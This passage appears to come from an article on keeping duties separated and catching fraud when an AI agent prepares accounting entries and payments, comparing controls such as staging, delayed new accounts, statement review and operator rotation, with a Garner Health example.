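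With reversible staging, the agent prepares its entries and changes in a draft area, and a person releases them to the live system. A reviewer can then find a wrong posting or a new account number, usually the same day, before it takes effect. Kenneth Paqvalén, the finance chief of Aptitude Software, told CFO Upside that a process that produces entries should also have a way to reverse mistakes, though his company sells software of this kind. A reversal should appear as a second entry beside the first, because deleting the wrong entry also deletes the evidence. Staging can't recover money already sent to another bank.

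An outsider who reads the bank statements can find payments that never reached the ledger, duplicate payments and unfamiliar names. If she reads them on the fifth of the following month, each payment is between 5 and 35 days old. She is unlikely to notice the forged note from the statement alone, because the payee's name looks right. A list of the accounts that received money for the first time that month would help. She would probably still miss an inflated invoice from a genuine supplier.

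Surprise re-performance means redoing a week's work from the original documents without warning. COSO recommends periodically redoing automated reconciliations by hand. The date should be random because, although the agent doesn't prepare for inspections, the person who configures it can, for example by restoring the threshold the night before. If every week has a one-in-eight chance of a check, a fault that recurs weekly lasts about eight weeks on average and has an 18% chance of going undetected for a whole quarter. A fault that occurs only once will most likely go undetected.

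Temporarily changing an agent's operator is modeled on mandatory leave. BaFin requires banks, depending on the scale and complexity of the trading, to hand each trader's positions to someone else for at least ten consecutive trading days a year, while the trader has no access to them. A fraud that needs daily attention tends to be exposed during that time.

An agent weakens this control because it can keep a fraud going while its operator is away. Suppose Dana has told the agent to pay $900 every Friday to a cleaning firm that doesn't exist. If she takes two weeks off and the agent carries on under her settings, the payments continue and nobody discovers the fraud. Replacing the model but keeping her prompt doesn't help, so the factory has to change both. It should lock Dana's login, stop her scheduled jobs, and have a colleague set up a second agent from instructions that someone else has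 approved. The new agent should start from the invoices, orders and bank records, not from the old agent's notes. If both agents process the same invoices for ten days and only one can pay, a program can list every difference between their results. This is much cheaper than hiring a second clerk for two weeks.

The table compares how the six controls apply to the forged note and to Dana's cleaning firm, assuming the factory allows payments of up to $1,000 without approval.

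| Control | Forged note, $18,400 once | Invented cleaning firm, $900 a week |
|---|---|---|
| Value limits | Before payment, if the approver checks the account | Never, but the loss stays under the weekly limit |
| Five-day delay for new accounts | Before payment, if someone contacts the supplier | Before the first payment, if someone asks who the firm is |
| Reversible staging | Before the new account number takes effect, if the reviewer questions it | Before the firm enters the supplier file, if Dana can't release the entry herself |
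| Outsider's review of statements | 5 to 35 days after payment, if she sees a list of new accounts | 5 to 35 days after the first payment, if she asks about the name |
| Surprise re-performance, one week in eight | A one-in-eight chance, after payment | After about eight weeks on average, or $7,200 |
| Yearly change of operator and agent | Probably never | After up to a year, or $46,800 |

A small office with time for only two of these should probably choose the delay for new accounts and the outsider's review of statements. The delay gives someone a chance to stop a payment to a stranger, and the review covers payments that went out by some other route. Almost every estimate in the table depends on somebody asking a question, so the accuracy of the estimates will vary with the people involved.

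### Garner Health's four accountants

Garner Health, an American company that helps businesses with healthcare costs, has almost 750 employees. Its finance chief, Jake Shuster, told CFO Upside that it has only four people in accounting and three in financial planning and analysis. He said bank reconciliations, the monthly close, forecasts and dashboards were "all really being generated through Claude". Garner has also moved to a more advanced accounting system and hired PwC as its auditor. Shuster wants the rigour of a listed company, although he says Garner won't go public soon.

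Shuster expects his accountants to know what good work looks like and to turn that knowledge into automated processes, which makes them configurers in the terms used here. The article does not describe who approves the entries, who can change Claude's instructions or who checks the reconciliations. Garner may have divided these duties well, but its example shows only that a company of this size can run its accounts with four accountants and an AI model, not how well the books are controlled.

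Four accountants are enough to divide the duties among three people and have a fourth to cover absences. Suppose each person is away on 12% of working days, independently of the others. In a team of three, somebody is missing on about 80 of 250 working days, and the other two then have to combine incompatible roles or wait. In a team of four, fewer than three people are present on only about 18 days. MaRisk requires the separation to hold even when someone is standing in for a colleague, so a small team should decide in advance who may replace whom. A company like Garner could also ask one of its planning analysts to read the bank statements, as long as that person posts no entries.

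One argument is that agents make separation of duties affordable for small firms. Barings' managers saw too little work for a full-time head of the Singapore back office, but an agent can do a quarter of a job for a quarter of the price or less. A colleague in London could have spent an hour a day controlling the agent's settings and reviewing the exceptions it flagged. In many small firms, the staff spend all their time preparing entries and have none left to check one another's work. If an agent prepares the entries, the staff can do checks such as phoning suppliers and reconciling accounts.

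The opposing argument is that agents remove the separation of duties because the firm needs fewer people. Suppose two clerks spend a combined 80 hours a week preparing payments and entries, and an agent takes over 60 of those hours. If the firm keeps both clerks, they have 60 hours a week for checking. If it dismisses one, the other still has 20 hours, which is plenty, but she would be checking work that she requested from an agent she configured.

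Both arguments accept that agents save labour, but they differ on what the firm does with the saving. There is some reason to expect the worse outcome, because firms often buy the software to cut staff costs, and the missing check causes no trouble until something goes wrong.

A firm that wants to save on staff but keep duties separate can keep three people, or bring in the third from outside. In an office with one clerk and one manager, the clerk can run the agent and the manager can approve the payments. The owner or an outside accountant can spend a few hours a month reconciling the bank statements, using their own bank login.
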